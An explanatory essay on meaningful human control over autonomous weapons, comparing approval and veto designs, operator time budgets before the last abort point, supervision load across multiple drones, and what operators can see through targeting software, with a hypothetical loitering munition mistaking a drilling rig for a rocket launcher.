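# Meaningful human control and the operator's ability to monitor and abort an autonomous weapon

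## Levels of autonomy and the idea of meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Some have been in service for decades. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that fire automatically on incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft while an operator watches (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*). Governments, armies and campaigners now disagree about how much autonomy to allow in other weapons. The debate is mostly about "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to be accountable for its effects, but there is no agreement on what counts as enough.

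In a hypothetical case, an army launches a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target or someone directs it to one. It flies over farmland where enemy crews have been firing rockets from trucks. After twenty minutes, the software matches a vehicle on a farm track with its profile of a rocket launcher. The vehicle is actually a well-drilling rig, a truck with a long steel mast lying along its bed.

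Suppose first that the munition sends its picture to an operator and attacks only if the operator actively approves. If the operator recognizes the mast, is looking at another screen, or loses the radio link, the munition keeps circling.

Now suppose the munition signals that it will attack in ten seconds and then dives unless the operator forbids it. The operator has a veto, an act that prevents an attack which would otherwise go ahead. During the dive, the operator can also abort, or stop an engagement already under way. This works only until the last abort point, the latest moment at which a stop command still changes the outcome.

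Or nobody watches at all. The munition dives, and the army finds out about the drilling rig later, if it ever does.

The same software makes the same mistake in both cases. If the operator does nothing, the weapon spares the truck when it needs approval to attack, but destroys it when the operator has only a veto.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The best-known vocabulary for these arrangements comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited by its number, Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revision did not radically change the policy. President Trump has since ordered another update, due by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so the 2023 wording may no longer be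 the latest.

Under the 2023 wording, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, used "human operator". Removing "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to hit.

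The supervised autonomous weapon ("operator-supervised" in the directive) is a kind of autonomous weapon, not an intermediate category between the other two. It selects and engages targets itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement, including after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous", which ordinarily refers to autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

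Academic writers more often speak of a person in, on or out of the loop. According to Noah Tan's Just Security analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), "in the loop" roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" matches supervised ones. "Out of the loop" would then describe weapons that run unsupervised.

The boundary of the semi-autonomous class depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The glossary excludes general classes and types, so a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a model of tank does not. The army in the invented case therefore had not selected a target in the directive's sense when it sent a munition to look for rocket launchers, and only the version with approval is semi-autonomous. Tan complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bound a group must be. The 2023 text is clearer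 than that about classes of target, but Tan has a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one as members of the original group.

The word "intended" also ties the category to how an army means to use a weapon, not only to what the weapon can do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The same drone can therefore be a supervised autonomous weapon in one unit and a semi-autonomous weapon in another.

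Semi-autonomous weapons include fire-and-forget missiles, which the operator aims at a chosen target but may be unable to recall. A weapon can let its operator choose the target without being able to stop the attack, or the reverse. A supervised autonomous weapon lets the operator stop the attack.

The directive does not ban any of these weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt from that review if they are meant to defend crewed sites and platforms, or deployed uncrewed vehicles, by firing at equipment and not at people.

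"Select and engage" is also the predominant definition outside the US government. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and critics of the weapons all use some version of it. It is broad enough to include older weapons such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has targeted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee called that definition out of step with everyone else's. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has worked on its own characterization, most recently in 2026.

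### Five levels of control

Three categories are too coarse for some purposes. An operator who picks one target out of six and an operator who answers yes or no to a single proposal are both in the loop, but they do different work. A finer scale appears in a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics and engineers who want limits on these weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapted it from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, changing mainly the last two levels:

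1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve before the attack.
4. Software selects and engages targets under the eye of a person who can override its choices and abort.
5. Software selects and attacks within goals that someone set at planning or activation, and no person takes any further part.

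What follows mainly concerns Level 4, the supervised autonomous weapon. It is the only level at which an attack goes ahead unless a person stops it.

| The invented case | If the operator does nothing | Directive 3000.09 | Loop | Level in Amoroso and Tamburrini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator must approve | No attack | Semi-autonomous | In | 3 |
| Operator may veto or abort | Attack | Supervised autonomous | On | 4 |
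| Nobody watches | Attack | Autonomous, unsupervised | Out | 5 |

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the scale to propose legal requirements. They reject a single formula for all weapons and propose levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions that states would have to negotiate based on the mission, the place and the technology. Level 3 would be enough for a target that planners already know and have mapped, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Level 4 would be enough only for purely defensive systems, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, in their usual role of shooting down shells and rockets. They regard level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the limits of space and time are so narrow that every targeting decision reliably traces back to a person. Weapons that loiter, swarm or use learned decision-making would need control closer to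 levels 1 and 2.

All three versions of the hypothetical case fail under these rules, including the one with operator approval. The munition loiters over farmland and searches for targets nobody knew of in advance, so the operator should choose the target rather than respond to a prompt.

They allow level 4, as an exception, for weapons that must react to sudden or massed attacks, and they concede in a note that some of these may need to respond faster than a human can react. So they accept supervision in exactly the setting where the supervisor is least likely to intervene usefully. The exception is plausible much more because the target is an incoming shell with nobody inside it than because a person is watching. That reasoning does not extend to a supervised weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles.

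The boundary of level 1 is also unclear. If someone fires a salvo of homing missiles at a particular line of tanks, Amoroso and Tamburrini count that as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But some versions of the British Brimstone missile can search a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out, and hit what they find there. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that in this mode the missile, not the operator, appears to take the targeting decision. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target by laser, because an earlier, purely autonomous Brimstone did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

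### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 with a policy paper on the UK's approach to autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre credit the group with using it first, but Amoroso and Tamburrini found it in an article on robotic warfare that T. K. Adams published in 2001–02. According to Horowitz and Scharre's summary of the 2013 paper, Article 36 called for adequate information about the target and the setting, a positive action by a person to initiate the attack, and accountability for the result.

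Article 36 wanted this control over "individual attacks", so the verdict on the veto version of the invented case depends on what counts as an attack. If the attack is the launch of the munition, the veto version passes, because somebody pressed the launch button. If the attack is the dive on the truck, it fails, because no one did anything to start the dive. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), Article 36 warned that growing autonomy would make it easier for states to stretch legal terms such as "attack". It also described "meaningful" as a placeholder that could be replaced by "sufficient" or "adequate".

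Roff and Moyes (2016) gave a fuller account in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to the CCW. (Moyes was managing partner of Article 36.) They start from two premises that almost everyone accepts. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control. The second premise matters for the invented case because an operator who approved every match by reflex would destroy the drilling rig just as surely as an unwatched munition would.

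From there Roff and Moyes derive four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The third element is the closest to an abort, but it is loosely defined. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where a weapon acts faster than humans can react, the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". On that reading, an automatic cut-off could intervene, though a person must still answer for the outcome.

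Article 36 later turned the same four elements into questions for the officials who review new weapons. How long will the system run, and how many times can it apply force? What can it report to a commander, and is that enough for the commander to judge whether it should continue? Can the commander switch it off or change its settings once it is running? The group didn't define which answers were acceptable, but it said that the answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need tighter limits on area and time.

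Horowitz and Scharre started from existing military practice. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). They point out that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies wholly on sensors and computers and may have seconds to decide, yet everyone treats that pilot as in control. They conclude that meaningful human control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control.

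The second component relies on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and particularly on three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or carry out an attack to take every feasible step to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Destroying the drilling rig raises a question of distinction, but if the truck had been a real launcher parked beside a farmhouse, the attack would have raised a question of proportionality.

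The three components do not include a duty to keep an abort available. In 2014, ICRAC had demanded a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack as one of its minimum standards, along with "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and time for deliberation. Horowitz and Scharre objected that, from the first thrown rock until the arrival of modern, advanced weapons, nobody could call off a projectile in flight. They argued that a standard that would prohibit weapons as old as the sling cannot capture what is new about autonomy.

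Horowitz and Scharre are right that the ICRAC wording is too broad, but their comparison with a thrown rock misses a difference. Whoever throws a rock has already picked the target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, when the operator's information may be twenty minutes old. Horowitz and Scharre note another difference, that a faulty autonomous weapon could strike many wrong targets. A stop command that comes too late for the first strike could still prevent the second. Neither point shows that every weapon needs an abort function, but together they make a case for one on weapons that search for long periods or fire repeatedly.

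This disagreement rests on another about what the standard is for. Some writers treat meaningful human control as a way to design and use weapons so that armies can obey existing law. Others want it to be a separate rule, under which a weapon could fully comply with IHL and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between these views, but they reasonably ask the second group what problem would remain once a weapon met every existing rule. The usual answers are that no person might be responsible when the weapon fails, and that a machine should not make life-and-death decisions even if it makes them well.

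### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They focus more on what makes the outcome depend on people than on physical controls such as buttons, and they set two conditions. Tracking requires that the whole system, human and technical, respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that at least one person in the history of its design and use understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person answerable for what it does.

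In the invented case, the relevant reasons are to destroy launchers and to spare farmers. The software responds to a shape, which is a proxy for a launcher but doesn't indicate whether a strike would harm farmers. An operator who must approve each strike can correct for this, provided that the picture is clear enough to tell a mast from a launch rail and that the operator actually looks. An operator who can only veto a strike has about ten seconds to make the same correction. With nobody watching, tracking fails over farmland but might hold over an empty stretch of sea, where only enemy vessels fit the profile. The tracking condition can therefore be met without an operator, and an operator who approves by reflex does not help to meet it.

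The tracing condition gives a different ranking of the three versions. Suppose the developers knew their software confused drilling rigs with launchers and told the commander but not the operator. The commander then satisfies the condition in all three versions, including the unwatched one, but the operator, whose name the log will show, satisfies it in none. If the developers told nobody outside the company, no one in the army understood what it was launching, and adding a veto would not change that.

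The people who meet these conditions need not be operators, so the theory supports the objection that it is a mistake to look to the operator for control. Under the theory, the supervisor of a level 4 weapon still has a definite job, which is to bring in, before the last abort point, a reason that the software has missed.

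## How much time an operator has to stop an attack

An operator who recognizes the mast on the drilling rig still has to stop the munition before it hits. If the operator runs out of time, the outcome depends on whether the weapon needed approval to attack or would attack unless the operator vetoed it.

### Approval and veto

Engineers distinguished these two designs long before the debate about autonomous weapons began. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, studying remotely operated undersea machines, put them on neighbouring steps of a ten-step scale of automation. Cummings and Mitchell reprint the scale in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. At step 5 the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At step 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Researchers also call approval "management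 by consent" and the veto "management by exception".

An operator may do nothing because they agree with the attack, are undecided, or are answering a radio call, or because the screen has frozen or an enemy is jamming the link. A weapon that allows only a veto attacks in all of these cases, while one that needs approval holds fire. The log of a veto system has the same blank entry whether the operator studied the picture and agreed or never looked. The log of an approval system is only somewhat more informative, since the operator may have approved by reflex.

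In missile defence, doing nothing can be the dangerous choice. If a warship's crew must approve every shot and the approval comes two seconds late, the incoming missile hits the ship. A loitering munition over farmland keeps circling if no one approves its attack. A real launcher may then fire again or drive away, but the army does not necessarily lose more than a chance to attack.

When the operator has too little time to decide, a weapon that needs approval to attack fails to attack targets it should have hit, while a weapon that attacks unless the operator vetoes it hits targets it should have spared.

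### The time budget

The time available runs from the moment a target first appears on the operator's display to the last abort point. The time needed is the sum of five parts:

- noticing that there is something to decide
- understanding what the weapon is about to hit
- deciding whether to stop it
- sending the command, including any radio delay
- the weapon's response

A veto works only if the time needed is no longer than the time available.

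In a hypothetical attack, a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. It appears on the operator's display at 15 km and 10 seconds later reaches 12 km, where the ship's defences must engage it. If the "missile" is actually a friendly jet, the operator has those 10 seconds to stop the ship from firing. The crew may have a little longer if they can destroy their own interceptor in flight, but they cannot call back shells from a gun.

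In the second example, a loitering munition dives 500 metres at 50 metres per second and can break off until it is 100 metres from the target. The operator has 8 seconds to stop the attack, while the munition covers the first 400 metres. If the munition also announces the attack 10 seconds before it dives, as in the farmland case, the operator has 18 seconds.

Suppose the operator takes 2 seconds to notice the alert, 3 to understand the picture and 1 to decide. Sending the command takes half a second, and the munition takes another half second to respond. The total is 7 seconds, which leaves 1 second to spare in an 8-second dive. An operator who looks at another screen for 2 seconds will be too late. (The response time is easy to count twice. If the 100-metre limit already allows for it, it doesn't belong in the time needed as well.)

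Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Illustrative case | Distance covered before it is too late | Speed | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile seen at 15 km | 3 km | 300 m/s | 10 s |
| Same missile, twice as fast | 3 km | 600 m/s | 5 s |
| Same missile, seen at 25 km | 13 km | 300 m/s | 43 s |
| Munition diving from 500 m | 400 m | 50 m/s | 8 s |
| Same munition, twice as fast | 400 m | 100 m/s | 4 s |
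| Same munition, diving from 1,000 m | 900 m | 50 m/s | 18 s |

A ship's own radar could detect a sea-skimming missile at about 25 km at most, the distance used in the table, because the Earth's curvature hides the missile beyond that if the antenna is 16 metres above the water and the missile 4 metres. A missile at 900 metres per second would cut the 43 seconds to 14. Short-range rockets don't leave much more time. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees to land 10 km away would be in flight for about 45 seconds, and the defenders need part of that time to work out where it will land and part to get an interceptor to the rocket.

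Designers can give the operator more time by showing the target earlier, without changing the weapon's speed. The operator may first see a target well after the software detects it. If the munition tracks a truck for a minute before it announces an attack, showing the truck to the operator at the start would add most of that minute. However, the operator would also see many vehicles that the software later rejects.

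*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses almost the same quantity to score human control over cyber weapons. Its score for time depends on the interval between an action becoming visible to the state that deployed the weapon and the action becoming irreversible. The score is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they are hours apart. But this measures only the time available, which means little without a measure of how long the judgment takes. Eight seconds may be enough to recognize a bus in clear daylight, while an hour may be too short to find out what malicious code has changed in a hospital's network.

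### Fan-out

The examples so far give the operator one weapon to watch. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out the idea, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, gave it in this form:

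number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long, on average, a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long, on average, a person needs to bring the machine back to peak performance.

If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds, one operator can handle five machines. The operator spends 15 seconds on the first machine, then 15 seconds on each of four others while the first runs unattended for a minute. The first then needs attention again.

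The operator in the example can manage at most five machines, and only without a break, because each machine takes a fifth of the operator's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the same operator could manage only three machines.

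The formula also applies only to machines that are identical and independent, meaning that none can do another's job or affect another's performance. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues use a stricter test, in which every machine's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose one of the five machines is a munition that has just begun its 8-second dive. An operator who spends a 15-second turn on another machine will lose the chance to stop the munition, so one person can supervise only that weapon during the dive.

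Good performance is also hard to define for a weapon. Olsen and Goodrich warn that measures of a robot's current progress can be badly wrong, and give the example of a robot that closes quickly on its goal while driving into a dead end. By the same kind of measure, a munition flying straight at the drilling rig is performing perfectly and needs no attention. A fan-out figure based on navigation therefore indicates how many munitions one person can keep in the air, not how many attacks that person can check.

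The usual way to raise fan-out is to give one command to many machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which applies the formula to an offensive swarm, cites earlier work that found a limit of eight to twelve robots per operator, and notes that a shared command greatly reduces the interaction time for each robot. Shared commands work well for searching a street but less well for attacks, because ten vehicles on a road may need ten separate judgments. An operator who approves or vetoes all ten together has either looked at ten pictures, which saves little time, or made the decision without seeing some of the vehicles.

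### When several weapons need attention at once

Fan-out is based on averages, but alerts do not arrive at regular intervals. Suppose one operator supervises ten munitions, each of which announces one attack at a random moment in a ten-minute period. Each alert takes 6 seconds of the operator's attention, so the operator is busy only 10% of the time. But after any given alert, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of the other nine munitions will start a dive within 8 seconds.

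If two munitions dive at the same moment, the operator spends 6 seconds on the first and has 2 seconds left for the second, which is too little time even to understand the picture. Real alerts would probably cluster more than this, because munitions searching the same area may find the same convoy.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, describes the same limit in a setting without weapons. It estimates from measurements of one robot on four tasks that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". It proposes queuing the alerts and pausing only the robots that are waiting for help.

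When one operator supervises several munitions, decisions can queue. If each attack needs the operator's approval, a waiting munition can keep circling, so the queue only delays the attack. If a munition attacks unless the operator vetoes it, its dive continues while the operator is busy with another, and the attack goes ahead without review. This is the strongest practical reason to treat the two designs differently when one person supervises several weapons.

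Cummings and Mitchell changed the formula to include waiting:

number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine waits mainly because the operator is busy with another machine or has not realized that this one needs help. With the earlier figures of 60 and 15 seconds, an average wait of 15 seconds reduces the result from 5 machines to 3. Cummings and Mitchell present even the version that includes waiting as an upper limit, not a prediction.

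### An experiment with a 30-second veto

The evidence for the revised formula comes from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it in full. The experiment is old and small, but it directly tested a veto over simulated weapons.

Twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat or an order to drop a target. Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 such events and one with 13.

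The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three. The first group had a table of times and targets, and the second had the same information as a coloured timeline. The third group's timeline also warned of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. In these three groups, a person had to arm and fire every weapon. In the fourth group, the computer did both once the drone had met the rules for the target, but the person had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

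The veto group had the highest overall scores and the least total waiting. Its members also seemed to understand best what was happening, perhaps because they had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch, but they were no better than the other groups at predicting what would happen next.

When a superior cancelled a target by text message, the participants had to make sure that no drone attacked it. Across all groups, they destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones, in which each person nominally had three chances to make the mistake. The veto group and the group with the plain table made more of these errors than the other two groups. Cummings and Mitchell interpreted the veto group's errors as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

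The comparison between groups is weak. The differences in wrong targets were not statistically significant, and the plain-table group did badly without any automatic firing. The experiment also had no group in which the computer proposed each shot and waited for approval, so it was not a strict comparison of veto and approval. Cummings and Mitchell summarize earlier studies in which Ruff and colleagues made that comparison with up to four drones. Approval gave the best performance and awareness in the first study, but a later one found no difference.

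Participants in the experiment had thirty seconds to veto an attack, three times as long as in the air-defence example, and the information that should have triggered a veto was already on the screen. They still let wrong attacks through. Thirty seconds may have been long enough for someone who was already looking at the right message, but operators also need time to notice it.

The waiting times support this. Waiting averaged 264 seconds for problems the operator had not noticed, 82 seconds while the operator worked on a problem and 35 seconds in the queue. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busy sessions into the formula, the number of drones one person could supervise fell by 36% to 67%. The fall was smallest in the veto group, where automatic firing had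 removed much of the work but the operators still failed to notice problems.

Overloaded participants coped in two ways. One attended to only two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. Ignoring some of the drones was the better strategy in this game. With weapons that attack unless someone vetoes, even an operator who stayed at the console would be leaving the ignored ones unsupervised.

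Cummings and Mitchell concluded that a veto may not be acceptable where a mistaken action has serious consequences, such as the wrongful release of a weapon, even though it can improve overall performance. They thought a veto was more suitable for reconnaissance. Their study had twelve participants, too few to fully support that conclusion, but it is consistent with the time budget calculations.

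### Larger fleets

Newer experiments use more drones, though not armed ones. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised simulated drones that were inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed the site as a three-dimensional model in front of them. Each pilot ran fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time, in varying order. The researchers paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked questions about the drones and the mission to test what the pilots had perceived, whether they understood it and whether they could predict what came next.

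| Result, averaged over six pilots | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (10-point scale) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness. Their figures suggest a safe limit below 10, because nearly all of the loss in awareness of the drones' condition came between 5 and 10 drones. The pilots kept a fairly good picture of the mission as a whole but lost track of which drones were in trouble and why. A supervisor who may have to stop one particular weapon needs that information. The numbers are rough because the study had only six pilots and their results varied widely.

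With 5 drones, the pilots often adjusted routes themselves, but with 15 they tended to leave the drones alone and respond to alarms. One licensed pilot called 5 comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Relying on alarms was tolerable here because the software could detect when it had a problem, and a drone that lost satellite positioning could hold its position or return home until the pilot got to it. If software mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher, the operator may get no alarm except the announcement of the attack.

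In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied the task of simply watching drones. In two online experiments, 34 people saw seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished between the second and fourth seconds, and the viewer had to name its colour afterwards. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy, but when the flock grew by eight, people were less accurate than with a steady flock of the same size. After a small reduction, people generally rated the task at least as demanding as with a steady flock of that size, although several said that seeing fewer drones was a relief.

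If an army sends a second wave of munitions to an operator who is already watching the first, the operator may be least reliable just after the new weapons arrive. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial, because software could usually report a missing drone. The viewers also answered after the clip had ended, whereas a weapon operator would have to judge and respond before the last abort point.

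### A swarm of 100 robots

The largest field trial took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last exercise in OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and small drones through a mock town. They wore virtual-reality headsets and could not see the robots directly.

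Sensors and a computer model repeatedly estimated each commander's workload from its mental, visual, auditory, speech and physical parts. About 390 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.2%) were in the overload range. The commanders were often overloaded but still completed their missions.

They managed this by using mission plans the team had prepared in advance, rather than controlling each robot individually. A commander could start a whole plan, part of one, or a single tactic such as surveying a building. Software then selected suitable robots nearby and worked out their routes. An account from Oregon State University, where Adams works, compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments.

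The exercise also removed the hardest part of an operator's judgment, which is deciding whether a target is real. Printed tags, similar to large barcodes, stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up what it represented and triggered any necessary response, so nobody could mistake a drilling rig for a rocket launcher. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots through a mission, but almost no evidence that one person can check the attacks of 100 weapons.

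An earlier DARPA programme, CODE, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, reports that some of the programme's trials were run with communications offline and satellite positioning unavailable. These trials show why autonomy is valuable to an army whose radios may fail, but the aircraft cannot receive a veto while the link is down, even if the commander is supervising only a few of them.

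*GURU* concludes from DARPA's trials that people should stop piloting and concentrate on setting goals and limits, handling exceptions and authorizing actions. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command*, arguing that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and operators who micromanage them, and that "command" is a better standard as people take charge of more robots. They base this standard on mission command, the military practice in which a leader sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates decide how to act.

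Hepworth and colleagues are right that nobody can micromanage 100 weapons, and there isn't enough time to micromanage even far fewer. But mission command also depends on shared understanding between leader and subordinate, and they rate machines "Yes and No" on a number of its principles. A soldier sent to destroy rocket launchers can walk up to the truck, see that it is a drilling rig and understand that the commander would not want it destroyed, but a munition that matches shapes cannot. A commander who relies on instructions given before launch therefore has to use them to protect the drilling rig, by restricting where the munition may search or what it may attack.

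## What the operator can see and understand

An operator who has enough time to stop an attack may still see no reason to. The person supervising the loitering munition sees the truck only through the munition's sensors and software. Any of several processing steps can remove the detail that would have identified the drilling rig.

### From sensor to symbol

Suppose the munition's camera takes a picture 1,000 pixels wide that covers a 500-metre width of farmland. Each pixel then covers half a metre, so a ten-metre truck is 20 pixels long and a mast half a metre thick is one pixel thick. If the camera zooms in until the picture covers 50 metres, the mast becomes ten pixels thick but a farmhouse 100 metres away drops out of view, so the operator needs both the wide picture and the close one.

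Designs vary, but the software typically works in five steps:

| Step | What the software does | What the operator may lose | What would help reveal an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Marks part of the picture as an object | Anything too small or faint to mark, such as people beside the truck | The original picture, with the surroundings |
| Track | Joins detections over time into one moving object | Gaps in which the sensor may have switched to another vehicle | The time of the last real sighting |
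| Classification | Picks the closest match from a fixed list | Anything not on the list, such as drilling rigs | The second-best match |
| Confidence value | Gives the match a score | How often such scores are right in this kind of place | Test results from similar terrain and traffic |
| Symbol | Puts an icon on a map | The picture, the score and the age of both | A quick way back to the picture |

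Operators can easily misread the confidence value. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) considers a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator would still have to decide whether 87% is enough to attack and what the other 13% means. Puscas doubts that the number would help much, and it could make the decision harder.

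The software's confidence score may also be wrong for the area where it is used. Suppose the software flags 90% of rocket launchers and only 1% of other trucks, in an area with 2 launchers and 500 other trucks. On average it flags 1.8 launchers and 5 other trucks, so only about one alert in four is correct, even if every alert has a score of 87%. The share of correct alerts depends on how many other trucks are in the area, which the software can't determine from one picture.

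The operator may also get no sign that the software has failed. AI can fail in ways users barely notice until it has done serious harm, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The operator of a supervised weapon has to catch the mistake before that harm occurs, often using a display that shows information from the same software.

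### Three levels of situation awareness

The operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In Mica Endsley's standard account, it has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. At the first level, the munition's operator sees a truck with something long on its bed. At the second, the operator realizes that the object is a drilling mast and the truck is probably civilian. At the third, the operator foresees that the munition will dive on the truck, and that two workers walking towards it will be there when the munition hits.

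A sharper picture helps mostly with the first level. An operator who has never seen a drilling rig may mistake one for a launcher even in a perfect image. The third level also requires knowledge of the weapon. According to Puscas, an interface should let the operator observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it.

People can also perceive something correctly but misunderstand it. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. One possible cause, according to Endsley's company, SA Technologies, is that the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. A supervisor could make the same kind of mistake by taking "tracking" to mean that the weapon is only watching a target when it is about to attack.

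The FleetScape experiment measured awareness by pausing to ask questions, a common method that *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) calls "freeze-probe" questioning. Other experimenters ask people to rate their own awareness, which is simpler but measures only how well informed they feel.

### Out of the loop

People who only watch a machine tend to be slower to notice that it has failed and to work out what is wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The phrase can be confusing here, because a supervisor is by definition "on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop, and argues that Endsley and Kiris mainly meant the information loop in their 1995 work on the problem. An operator with a working abort button and a misleading display is in the control loop but out of the information loop.

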